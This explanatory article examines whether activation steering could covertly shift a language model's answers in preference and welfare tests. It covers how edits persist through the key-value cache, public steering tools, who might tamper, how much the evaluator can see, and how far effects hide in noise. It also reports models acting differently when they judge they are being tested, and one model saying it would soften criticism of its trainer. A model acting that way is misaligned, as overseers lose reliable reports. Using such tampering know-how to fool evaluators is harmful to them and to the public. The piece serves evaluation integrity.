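# Can activation steering change an AI's stated preferences without evaluators noticing?

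## What it would mean to tamper with a preference test

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies train these models to answer as a helpful assistant would, and researchers have started to ask the resulting assistants what they like, such as whether they would rather write a poem or debug some code. Researchers use the answers to survey the values a model has picked up in training and to assess its welfare, meaning whether things could go well or badly for the model itself. The evidence includes both stated preferences, which are what a model says it prefers, and revealed preferences, which are what it picks or does when it has the choice. The usual test item is a pairwise choice, in which the model must pick one of two options.

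In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models that anyone can download, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They also used a technique called activation steering on Gemma. While it processed the words of one task, they added a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, which shifted its choice towards that task. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stayed the same. The team used steering to study how preferences work inside a model, but someone else could use it to falsify a preference test. Whether an evaluator could tell depends on how the edit travels through the model and how much of the model the evaluator can see.

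### From the question to the answer

An evaluator might ask a model, "Would you rather do task A, summarise a news article, or task B, write a poem about rain?" Software cuts this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers tend to use the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (5,376 of them in Gemma-3-27B), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector at each token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at a position, which is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. The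 numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token are its activations.

Attention moves information between positions, while the rest of a layer works on one position at a time. For each token, an attention unit computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and mixes the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. The mixture goes into the current token's residual stream. Attention in these models doesn't use later tokens, so the word "rain" can affect only the tokens that follow it.

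After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, from which the software draws the next token. If "A" scores 3 and "B" scores 2, then "A" is about 2.7 times as likely as "B", or 73% against 27% if no other token is possible. The software adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

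Servers avoid repeating all of this computation for each new token. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) describes two phases, in which the model first processes the whole prompt ("prefill") and then produces its answer token by token ("decode"). During prefill, the server stores the keys and values of every prompt token at every layer in the key-value cache. The model reuses them for later tokens instead of recomputing them. Option encoding, the stage at which the model processes the words of each option, happens entirely during prefill. The model doesn't process the words "write a poem about rain" again during decode, so they affect the answer only through their stored keys and values.

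### Adding a vector

The standard form of activation steering is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the steering strength, and h' is what the next layer receives in place of h. A negative α reverses the direction of steering.

One source for v is contrast. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took two prompts, say one about love and one about hate, ran both through the model and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. A single pair gives a noisy result. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many. They took multiple-choice questions, mainly from existing test sets of the AI company Anthropic, in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as flattery,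 and the other its opposite. Each question went through the model twice, once with the letter of the first answer at the end and once with the letter of the second, and they recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the mean of the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes whatever the two share. If activations had only two numbers, one pair might be (3, 1) and (1, 1), and another (4, 5) and (2, 5). The second number varies a lot between questions but is the same within each pair, so both differences are (2, 0). Their average, also (2, 0), is the vector.

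How well a steering vector works depends a lot on which activations are averaged to make it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the later steps fixed and varied the source text and the token at which they read the model's state. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for a behaviour, before the model has answered, worked in 48% of cases on average across three models, compared with about 20% for vectors from answers that already display the behaviour.

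The other common source is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. Gilg and colleagues first fitted a utility score for each task to the model's choices. They then trained a linear regression, score ≈ w·x + b, to predict this score from the activations x at the token that closes the user's message. The weights w form the preference vector, a direction in the residual stream along which the predicted score rises. Adding it to an option's activations moves them towards those of tasks the model tends to pick. The model's choices may not change, however. On Qwen the probe predicted scores even better than on Gemma, yet steering with its vector hardly changed the choices.

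Someone who has a steering vector must still choose the position, the layer and the strength at which to add it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the position where the vector is read and the position where it is added. People find the best layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller of their two Llama 2 models. In Gemma, steering worked from layer 17 to layer 26 and peaked at 23, although the probe predicted best at layer 32. Too much strength wrecks the text, and the limit depends on where the vector is added. For one Gemma model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set the maximum factor at 50 when adding the vector to the last prompt token, but only 5 when adding it to every prompt token.

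### Why the prompt and the weights look untouched

Suppose a tamperer adds αv to the residual stream right after layer 23, only at the tokens of task B. The prompt is unchanged, and a checksum would confirm that the weights file is too. The tampering changes only temporary numbers in the graphics processor's memory.

Layer 24 now computes its keys and values from the edited stream. Both are linear projections of it, as *InfoFlow KV* (2026) sets out: the key is a weight matrix W times h. With the edit, that becomes

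W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

so the cached key moves by αWv, and the cached value moves in the same way under its own matrix. (Real models rescale h before this step, which changes the size of the shift but does not in general cancel it.) The layers above inherit the change and store shifted keys and values of their own. Any later token that attends to task B then retrieves the shifted versions, long after the addition itself has stopped. The tokens before task B keep exactly the activations they would have had, and so do task B's own tokens in the layers below the edit.

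This route has good experimental support. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied a steering vector only while the model built its cache for an earlier turn of a conversation whose text they had fixed in advance. They removed the vector before asking their question, but the answer probabilities still shifted, and only the cache could have carried the effect. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models by editing as few as four prompt tokens and nothing during the answer. They attribute the effect mainly to an implicit edit of the key-value cache. Their setup differs considerably from a preference test, because they edited the first and last tokens of the prompt and used vectors that made the model talk about a chosen concept. They also had to train those vectors specially, since ordinary ones do not convert easily.

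Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, which on Gemma swung the choice across nearly its whole range. They also took the activations at the token that closes the user's message in a prompt with the two tasks in reverse order, and copied them into the original prompt. This flipped the choice in 57% of cases. Copying a single layer worked from about layer 25 to layer 34, mostly above the layers where steering the options works. This is tentative evidence that the model evaluates each option as it reads it, gathers the result at the end of the prompt and answers from there.

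Ordinary caching could make an edit persist after someone deletes the steering code. Many servers reuse a cache for every request that opens with the same text, which *Tutti* (2026) describes as prefix caching. If a server built the cache for a standard test prompt while the steering was on, the edit would affect later requests with that prompt for as long as the server kept the cache.

### From choices to utility scores

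Evaluators rarely stop at single choices. They put many pairs to the model and fit a utility score u to each option, so that differences between scores predict the choices. A common form is the logistic rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If two tasks have equal scores, the rule predicts that the model will pick each one 50% of the time. Suppose a model picks task A over task B in 73 trials out of 100, and task B over task C in 73 out of 100. A gap of 1 between scores produces 73%, so the scores could be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The rule then predicts that the model will pick A over C in 88% of trials, which the evaluator can check. Only the gaps matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would work just as well. Gilg and colleagues used a similar rule, a Thurstonian model, which replaces the logistic curve with a bell curve. Its scores have an arbitrary scale as well as an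 arbitrary zero.

Now suppose someone steers task C's tokens whenever C appears, strongly enough to raise its score by 3. C beats A in 73% of trials and B in 88%, while A still beats B in 73%. The new scores, 3 for C, 2 for A and 1 for B, fit the choices as well as the old ones did, and a model that genuinely preferred C would produce the same scores. Real steering may be less uniform. If it helped C against some tasks but not others, the scores would fit the choices less well.

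### Who could do it

The evaluator is testing the served model, which is the whole running system: the weights, any hidden instructions, any edits made at run time, and the procedure that samples tokens. Anyone who controls the software between the weights and the reply can steer the model.

The tools for this kind of tampering are public. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) builds steering into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It wraps the model's layers when the model loads and leaves the weights unchanged. It can add a steering vector at chosen layers, positions, tokens or stages, for example while the model processes the prompt but not while it answers. On a small test model, steering one layer at every token lowered throughput on long outputs by about 4% and delayed the first token of a single request by roughly two milliseconds. An evaluator querying the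 model over the internet would struggle to notice these delays.

Four parties might be able to use such a tool. The motives that follow are hypothetical. Xu and colleagues present their software as a tool for control and research, and they report no case of anyone using it against an evaluator.

- The developer that trained the model might want a welfare assessment to find it content with its work, or a value survey to find no taste for power. Retraining could achieve the same, but it changes the weights and may change much else. Steering can run during the test and stop afterwards.
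- A hosting company that runs somebody else's model might want it to favour short, cheap tasks, or might want a competitor's model to look bad.
- An insider with access to the serving code might act without the employer's knowledge, perhaps out of a firm conviction about whether AI systems have welfare at all.
- An intruder in the serving software might want to embarrass the developer, or to discredit the people who run the test.

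Steering a model during an evaluation can have a legitimate purpose. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that researchers commonly propose activation steering as a defence against this. If a developer has steering code in its evaluation system for this reason, the important question is whether the evaluator knows about it.

### What the evaluator can see

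Evaluators differ enormously in what they can inspect. Four levels of access cover most of the ground.

| Access | What the evaluator has | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | The replies to prompts of the evaluator's choosing | Repeats, rewordings, swapped options |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | Small shifts that the replies hide |
| A trusted copy of the weights | The same model on the evaluator's own machine | A reference run: the same prompt with no intervention |
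| The running system's activations | The numbers inside the served model as it answers | A direct look at the place where the edit happens |

An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities can detect much smaller changes in its preferences than one who sees only its text. Telling a 73% preference from a 70% one takes about a thousand repeats with text alone, but a single request shows the figure when probabilities are available. In the simplest version of the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, steering raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone reading the replies would have seen "no" almost every time.

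The last two kinds of access complement each other. A trusted copy shows how the model answers without an edit, but the evaluator still needs output from the served model to compare with those answers. Activations from the running system show its actual internal state, but it may be hard to tell whether that state is normal without a reference run from the trusted copy. A host that edits the activations could also record them just before the edit and give the evaluator the unedited version.

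Whether an edit is undetectable depends on the evaluator's level of access. An edit is undetectable at a given level if no check using only that access can flag tampered runs more often than untampered ones. A check's false positive rate is the share of untampered runs it wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 5%, a check that catches 90% of tampered runs is useful, but one that catches 6% is barely better than flagging 5% of runs at random. The same edit can be undetectable to someone who only reads the replies and obvious to someone who can compare activations with a reference run. Even an evaluator with every kind of access can miss the edit if nobody thinks to run that comparison.

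## How AI preferences and welfare are measured, and what evaluators may inspect

Most preference tests use only the lowest level of access, the model's text answers. They differ in what they offer the model, and that determines which words a tamperer would have to steer.

### Ways of asking

Much current work follows Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who in *Utility Engineering* gave models 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and had them choose between two at a time. That makes 124,750 possible pairs, so the team used the earlier answers to decide which pairs to ask about next. They then fitted utility scores to the choices. Larger models turned out to have more orderly preferences. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. (No set of scores can fit a cycle.)

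The team also turned the scores into exchange rates, for example by comparing numbers of lives in different countries. By this measure GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued a life in some countries several times as highly as a life in the United States. A developer might badly want to hide such a result, and a rival might want to fake one. The choices are hypothetical, since no evaluator can save or end the lives in question, so they are closer to stated preferences than to behaviour.

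Gilg and colleagues applied the same method to tasks that a model can carry out. They drew these from real user requests, maths problems and several other collections, including one of situations that some models try to leave. A pool of 6,000 tasks has nearly 18 million pairs, and a study can ask a model about only a small fraction of them. Each score therefore depends on a limited number of comparisons, and the fitting procedure estimates the results for the remaining pairs.

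Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured the gap between stated and revealed preferences. They had four widely used models choose between general principles, then gave them concrete situations in which the principles pulled apart. A model might say that honesty matters more than kindness, for instance, and then advise someone to praise a friend's terrible novel. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its basic form is

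D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of each answer to the general question and q is its probability in the concrete situation. D is zero if the two match. If a model picks honesty 90% of the time on the general question and 60% of the time in the concrete situation, D is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Gu and colleagues found that a minor change in the prompt's format could often reverse the preferred choice, across models and kinds of preference. Steering a model only during its pairwise choices would also create a gap between its stated preferences and its choices. But untampered models have such gaps too, so finding one is only weak evidence of steering.

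An older design measures how strong a preference is by trading it off against points in a game. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models that the highest-scoring option came with pain of a given intensity, or that a lower-scoring one came with pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each switched away from the highest-scoring option in most responses once the intensity passed a threshold, in at least one version of the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was. These models are all long out of date, and the experiment can't show that any of them felt pain, because the pain was only a word in the prompt. But a threshold gives researchers a finer measure than a single choice, because it can move without the preference reversing. Someone tampering with a model could therefore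 change the published result by moving the threshold slightly.

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) continued real user conversations and let the model leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a direct question about whether it wanted to go. Models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. The researchers thought these rates were too high as an estimate for real use, because many of the conversations contained another model's replies, which could raise the rate as much as fourfold, and because the direct question produced false positives. Their corrected range was 0.06% to 7%. Leaving also differed from refusing, since prompts designed to break a model's safety training tended to lower refusals and raise departures.

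That test describes only one option, the exit. A tamperer who wanted the model to seem content could try adding a steering vector to the model's activations on the words that describe it. If this worked, the evaluator would see a model that rarely left, but some untampered models rarely leave either, so a low exit rate alone would not reveal the tampering.

### How far answers move without tampering

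Some of the variation is due to chance. If a model chooses task A over task B 73% of the time, it will usually choose A between 11 and 18 times in 20 repeats. More repeats reduce this variation, but they don't reduce a bias that affects every repeat in the same way.

The order of the options is one such bias. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, and in which the order and labels of the options influenced models' answers to surveys. To see what this does to a preference test, suppose that the real gap in score between task A and task B is d, and that coming first is worth an extra b. Under the logistic rule, the model picks A with probability

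1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) when A comes first, and 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b))) when it comes second.

If the model likes both tasks equally and b is 1, these are 73% and 27%. They average 50%, which is correct. If d is also 1, the probabilities become 88% and 50%, which average 69%, although a model without the bias would pick A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to the average would put the gap at 0.8 instead of 1. So randomising the order, as Gilg and colleagues did, stops the bias from favouring any particular task but makes real preferences look weaker than they are.

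The size and direction of the bias vary between models. Tang and colleagues had ten language models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each one put the correct answer. Llama models favoured A on several tasks, Qwen and DeepSeek models leaned towards B, and Gemini models towards B and C. Almost none of the models used D as often as chance would. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first position. Asking for a balanced spread reduced the bias a lot in some models but much less in the smaller ones. Writing a question differs from stating a preference, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that an evaluator has to measure the bias separately for each model and format, because a correction worked out with lettered options may fail without the letters.

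The choice of answers can matter even more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether surveys of models' cultural values measure something stable. They found large changes between supposedly equivalent formats, and little sign that a model's agreement with a culture on some questions predicted its agreement on others. They also retested the exchange rates between lives in different countries. When the model could answer that it had no preference, it mostly did. A forced choice turns even the slightest lean into a pick, and with enough repeats the fitted scores will rank the options by that lean. The lean is still a real property of the model under forced choice, but it may not deserve to be called a value. A tamperer could exploit this confusion, because a small push changes the most answers when the model is nearly indifferent.

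Instructions elsewhere in the prompt can broadly change a model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues told a model to take on various personas and fitted scores to each persona's choices. The scores of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the ordinary assistant, so the two tended slightly towards opposite preferences. Milder instructions, such as telling the model that it adored cheese, also changed its choices on related tasks. An evaluator who can't see a model's hidden instructions therefore can't tell whether an odd result comes from steering, those instructions or the model itself.

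The format of a conversation can also change the result. Since 2025 Anthropic has tested what happens when two copies of a Claude model talk to each other freely, because early versions tended to drift into spiritual talk. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, compared this set-up with a monologue by a single copy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% for spiritual behaviour in the two-copy test and 98% in the monologue. Opus 4.8 scored 3.5% in the monologue. Anyone who had seen only the two-copy results would have concluded that the behaviour disappeared several versions earlier than it did.

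A surprising answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering. To spot steering, an evaluator needs to know how much the same model's answers normally vary in the same format, which requires earlier runs that the evaluator has reason to trust. Repeating one fixed test reduces the natural variation and makes tampering easier to detect, but it also lets a tamperer write code that recognises the test.

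### The published welfare assessments

Anthropic includes a welfare assessment in its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new Claude models. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced its latest pair, which share one underlying model but have different levels of safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in their welfare assessment. The methods are easiest to follow in the 1 September assessment of their predecessor, Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

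Interviews make up the largest part of that assessment. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, interviewed Mythos 5.1 using 41 opening questions on topics such as consciousness, its control over its situation and its eventual retirement. Opus 4.7 ran around 25 interviews per question, roughly a thousand in total, and varied its manner and follow-up questions. When a question concerned something Mythos 5.1 might object to, Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The average rating was 4.41, slightly above neutral.

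Anthropic also measured how much an interviewer could shift these ratings. Interviewers told to lead the model in a positive direction and those told to lead it in a negative one obtained ratings 0.69 points apart on average. In the ordinary interviews, Opus 5 averaged 4.66, only 0.25 above Mythos 5.1, so an interviewer who tries to lead the model can make more difference than there is between the two models. A separate model judged how consistent the answers were across repeated interviews and gave them 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position. Consistency helps rule out chance but not steering, because a vector applied in every interview could make the answers just as consistent.

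In 93.9% of responses, the model mentioned that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and in 89.8% that its introspection was too weak for its reports to be reliable. Anthropic doubts that these caveats come from advanced self-awareness and suggests that the training data may have contained discussions of the problem. When researchers showed a draft of Anthropic's passage about these caveats to three copies of the model, all three objected to it.

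Human researchers interviewed those three copies at greater length, gave them internal documents about their development and let them ask questions. Each copy rated its situation 5 out of 7. The researchers also asked what the model would not consent to, and in at least two of the three interviews it named covert steering of its values or of what it tells users. In the automated interviews, it accepted steering for safety and research, with a preference that developers use it judiciously elsewhere. The objection to covert steering bears directly on tampering with a welfare test, which would covertly steer what the model tells its evaluators. But the objection is imperfect evidence of the model's wishes, because anyone able to steer its other answers could steer this one too.

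Anthropic had also interviewed unfinished versions of the model at regular points in the later stages of training, using a fixed set of 41 questions and a document explaining why it was asking. The model's views settled early and then stayed the same. One version said it would soften its criticism of Anthropic because "the audience is also the trainer". Evaluators can compare new answers with these earlier ones, but a tamperer could also use them to learn which answers would look normal.

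For task preferences, Anthropic ran a 50-round tournament over 3,640 realistic tasks and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo ratings are rescaled utility scores, with a gap of 1 in the logistic rule equal to about 174 Elo points. The model's highest-rated tasks included questions about AI alignment and introspection, as well as urgent problems with deadlines. Its lowest-rated tasks involved sabotage, harassment and manipulation. A second test varied one feature of a task at a time, such as its difficulty or stakes, and measured how often the model chose that task over a fixed set of reference tasks. Mythos 5.1 preferred high stakes more strongly than Opus 5 or Mythos 5 did.

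A rough calculation shows what size of edit these ratings could hide. Suppose every task meets one evenly matched opponent per round. After 50 rounds, a task's expected number of wins is 25, with a standard error of about 3.5. This makes its utility score uncertain by about 0.28, or 49 Elo points, so tampering that raised one task's score by 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Raising a whole category of 100 tasks by the same amount would be easier to detect. If the errors are independent, averaging over the 100 tasks cuts the uncertainty to about 0.03, and the shift would be clear in comparison with a run from before the tampering. Without that earlier run, the shift would look like an ordinary preference for that kind of task.

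Finally, Anthropic had the model choose between improvements to its own circumstances and benefits to users. One of the improvements was a right to be consulted before experiments with feature steering, a form of activation steering that uses directions researchers have linked to particular concepts. Mythos 5.1 chose the improvement over greater helpfulness in 25% of trades, compared with 41% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 often argued that the change would benefit users as well, and when Anthropic removed responses that made this argument, its figure dropped to 13%. Both figures accurately summarize the same data, so it's hard to say which one measures the preference, and a fair amount of steering could go unnoticed within the difference between them.

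Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card. For the automated interviews, the same company trained the model, served it, supplied the interviewer and published the results. Readers of the card have even less than the lowest level of access, because they see only averages and selected quotations, not the full replies. An insider could also shift these averages without modifying Mythos 5.1, for example by changing the interviewer's instructions or the model that grades the answers. Checking Mythos 5.1's activations would not reveal either change.

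These interviews, choices and trades all rely on text that the model wrote. Anthropic also has tools for looking inside its models and has used them in welfare work, including probes for emotions in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.2, it used internal measurements on a large scale in the alignment audit, a separate set of tests for harmful behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript, and a judge then scores how far certain internal states shaped what the model did. The judge found that in 43% of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the behaviour changed as a result.

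Anthropic concedes that, in its welfare results, it can't yet separate the effects of a model's character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare. Steering would add another possible cause. But a company that already records internal states for thousands of transcripts could presumably do the same for preference tests and keep the records for others to examine.

Outside groups have had a small part in this work. The April assessment included findings from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems. One of its researchers co-wrote the steering study by Gilg and colleagues. Eleos had also interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, and found that the model's statements about its own consciousness depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the question. Using an outside interviewer removes one source of error, the company's temptation to ask friendly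 questions. But if the company still runs the model, the interviewer has to trust that nobody is editing it between the question and the reply.

### Who may look inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 under broadly similar conditions. For ten business days, it could send the model prompts through an API and read its replies and reasoning (METR, 2026). Much of METR's assessment relied on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

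Evaluators benefit from seeing a model's reasoning and from testing a developer's most capable internal models. Four developers gave METR both kinds of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including raw chains of thought (the text a model writes to itself before it answers). But a chain of thought is output that the model produces after steering has already affected how it processes the options, so it might explain the new preference without showing any trace of the edit.

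Evaluators' access widened considerably in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six-person team received company hardware and desks, and has nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

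This is much more than API access, but having the same access as a risk-assessment team doesn't establish that METR can check for steering. Such a team may test models without ever recording activations or reading the code that serves them. If Anthropic's own team can do those things, METR probably can too. The announcement promises evaluators deep access to the company's information, which is broader and vaguer than permission to inspect a particular server while it answers a particular prompt.

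In METR's first big report under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it could state its main conclusions about risk freely. If METR ever found steering code in a preference test, it could presumably report that something was wrong, but the public might have to take the explanation on trust because details of the serving software are commercially sensitive. Readers also have to rely on whoever ran a preference test if nobody else can repeat it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face,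 who argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They work within an agreed scope and in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

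Whether evaluators would notice steering depends more on the agreed scope of their work than on its general label. Six people from Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look at whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control during training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Both projects are about what the model might be doing wrong, and neither is designed to look for people tampering with a preference test. Reviewers checking the quality of internal tests could find such tampering by chance if they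 traced how the company produced the answers. Goodfire is probably the best equipped of the four to find it, since its business is reading and editing models' activations, but it would still need permission to examine the system that answers the test while it is answering.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model without the provider's invitation, either to check that the provider is complying or to investigate systemic risks, and it may appoint independent experts to do this. It can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, although "technical means" is broad enough to include them. Steering code has to be somewhere in the serving software, so source code could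 show that a provider is able to steer the model. But a provider with legitimate uses for steering would have such code anyway, and the Commission would still need logs or a live inspection to find out whether it was running during a given test. The evaluation must also serve one of the two purposes in Article 92. A survey of a model's values might bear on systemic risk if it tested whether the model wants power, for example, but a test of whether the model enjoys its work would be much harder to justify.

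Ordinary researchers have none of these arrangements, and what they can check depends mainly on which model they study. With enough hardware, they can do their own reference run on Gemma or Qwen. The most detailed welfare assessments are of Claude, but only Anthropic holds Claude's weights, so an outside evaluator would need Anthropic's help to do a reference run.

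## Steering the words of an option to change the choice

The strongest evidence that this kind of tampering could work comes from experiments on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues steered the words of two tasks and could almost always control which one the model picked. They couldn't do the same with Qwen, and similar experiments on other models have had mixed results, so success depends heavily on the details of the method.

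### Finding the preference vector

The team split its 6,000 tasks into 4,000 for training the probe, 1,000 for tuning it and 1,000 for testing it. It measured the utility scores of the test tasks in a separate run, so that quirks of the run that supplied the training scores couldn't inflate the probe's test results.

For training, Gemma read one task at a time. Each task supplied 5,376 activations, more than the number of training tasks, so an ordinary regression could match every training score exactly and still predict new ones badly. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

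Σ (uᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

Here uᵢ is the utility score of task i, xᵢ is its activations, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the fitted scores and accounted for about three quarters of their variation. A probe could do fairly well just by learning that Gemma tends to choose maths problems and recognising them. To test for this, the team left one topic at a time out of the training data and then predicted the scores of tasks on that topic. The correlation fell only to 0.83. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about but has no part in Gemma's choices, did worse, especially on new topics.

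The original probe also tracked changes in preference when the task stayed the same. The team gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography to adopt and varied one sentence so that the character either loved or hated a certain subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task on that subject first out of 50. When Gemma played the evil persona, the probe could rank harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual order, but only when the team read the activations at the end of a reply that carried out the task.

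These results don't show that the vector affects what Gemma chooses. A thermometer predicts whether people will put on a coat, but warming the thermometer won't make them take it off. To find out whether Gemma uses the vector, the team had to change the activations and see whether its choices changed.

### Pushing two tasks apart

The team steered the two tasks of each pair in opposite directions at layer 23:

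h' = h + cNŵ for one task, and h' = h − cNŵ for the other.

Here ŵ is the preference vector scaled to a length of 1, N is the average length of the residual-stream vectors at that layer, and c is the strength. At a strength of 0.06, the edit is 6% as long as a typical vector.

At this strength, Gemma picked the task with the added vector in about 99% of the trials in which it made a choice. At −0.06, it picked that task in about 1%. These two figures are one result, because reversing the sign of c is equivalent to swapping the two tasks' roles. The team ran every pair both ways and pooled the trials, so the percentages must add up to 100. For the same reason, the figure without steering is 50% by design, even though Gemma clearly preferred one of the tasks in many pairs.

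The test used 150 pairs of tasks, balanced between harmless and harmful. Steering worked about equally well when both tasks were harmless, when both were harmful and when there was one of each, so it could make Gemma choose a harmful task over a harmless one it would normally prefer. The team presented each pair in both orders, which rules out a preference for whichever task comes first. Refusals stayed close to their normal rate. A sharp rise could have made the 99% figure misleading, because it excludes them.

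A random vector of the same length had no effect, so the result doesn't come from simply disturbing the activations. But this test is fairly easy to pass. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models an edit's effect on a preference as depending on how far the edit moves the activations along the preference direction. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.014, so a random vector would typically move the activations only about 1.4% as far along that direction as the steering vector does. A harder test would use a direction with its own meaning, such as how much a passage stands out. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on how salient a task is in its context.

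Steering only one of the two tasks worked about half as well, moving the choices by roughly 50 percentage points in total. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of this effect came from subtracting the vector. Subtracting enough of it from a task stopped Gemma from choosing that task, while adding it made the task only slightly more likely to be chosen. The team thinks Gemma's preference for most harmless tasks may already be so strong that adding the vector can't increase it much. The evil persona fits this explanation, because it dislikes harmless tasks before steering, and adding the vector to one of them made the persona choose that task more than 70% of the time.

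Because of this asymmetry, someone who wanted Gemma to seem to love summarising the news would get further by making the alternatives less attractive than by making summarising more attractive. The steering code would then have to recognise the favoured task and steer the words of whichever task the evaluator had paired with it, which is more complicated than always steering the same words.

### Other personas

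The team repeated the experiment while Gemma played six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona, using the same vector from the ordinary assistant each time. When the team steered both tasks, Gemma chose the favoured one in about 95% of trials on average, and the total swing ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points.

Steering could make the evil persona pick helpful tasks, even though its instructions told it to despise them. This counts against the explanation that the vector makes Gemma follow its instructions more closely. Steering still worked when the team moved those instructions to an earlier message, though slightly less well. A tamperer might therefore be able to use one vector under many different hidden instructions.

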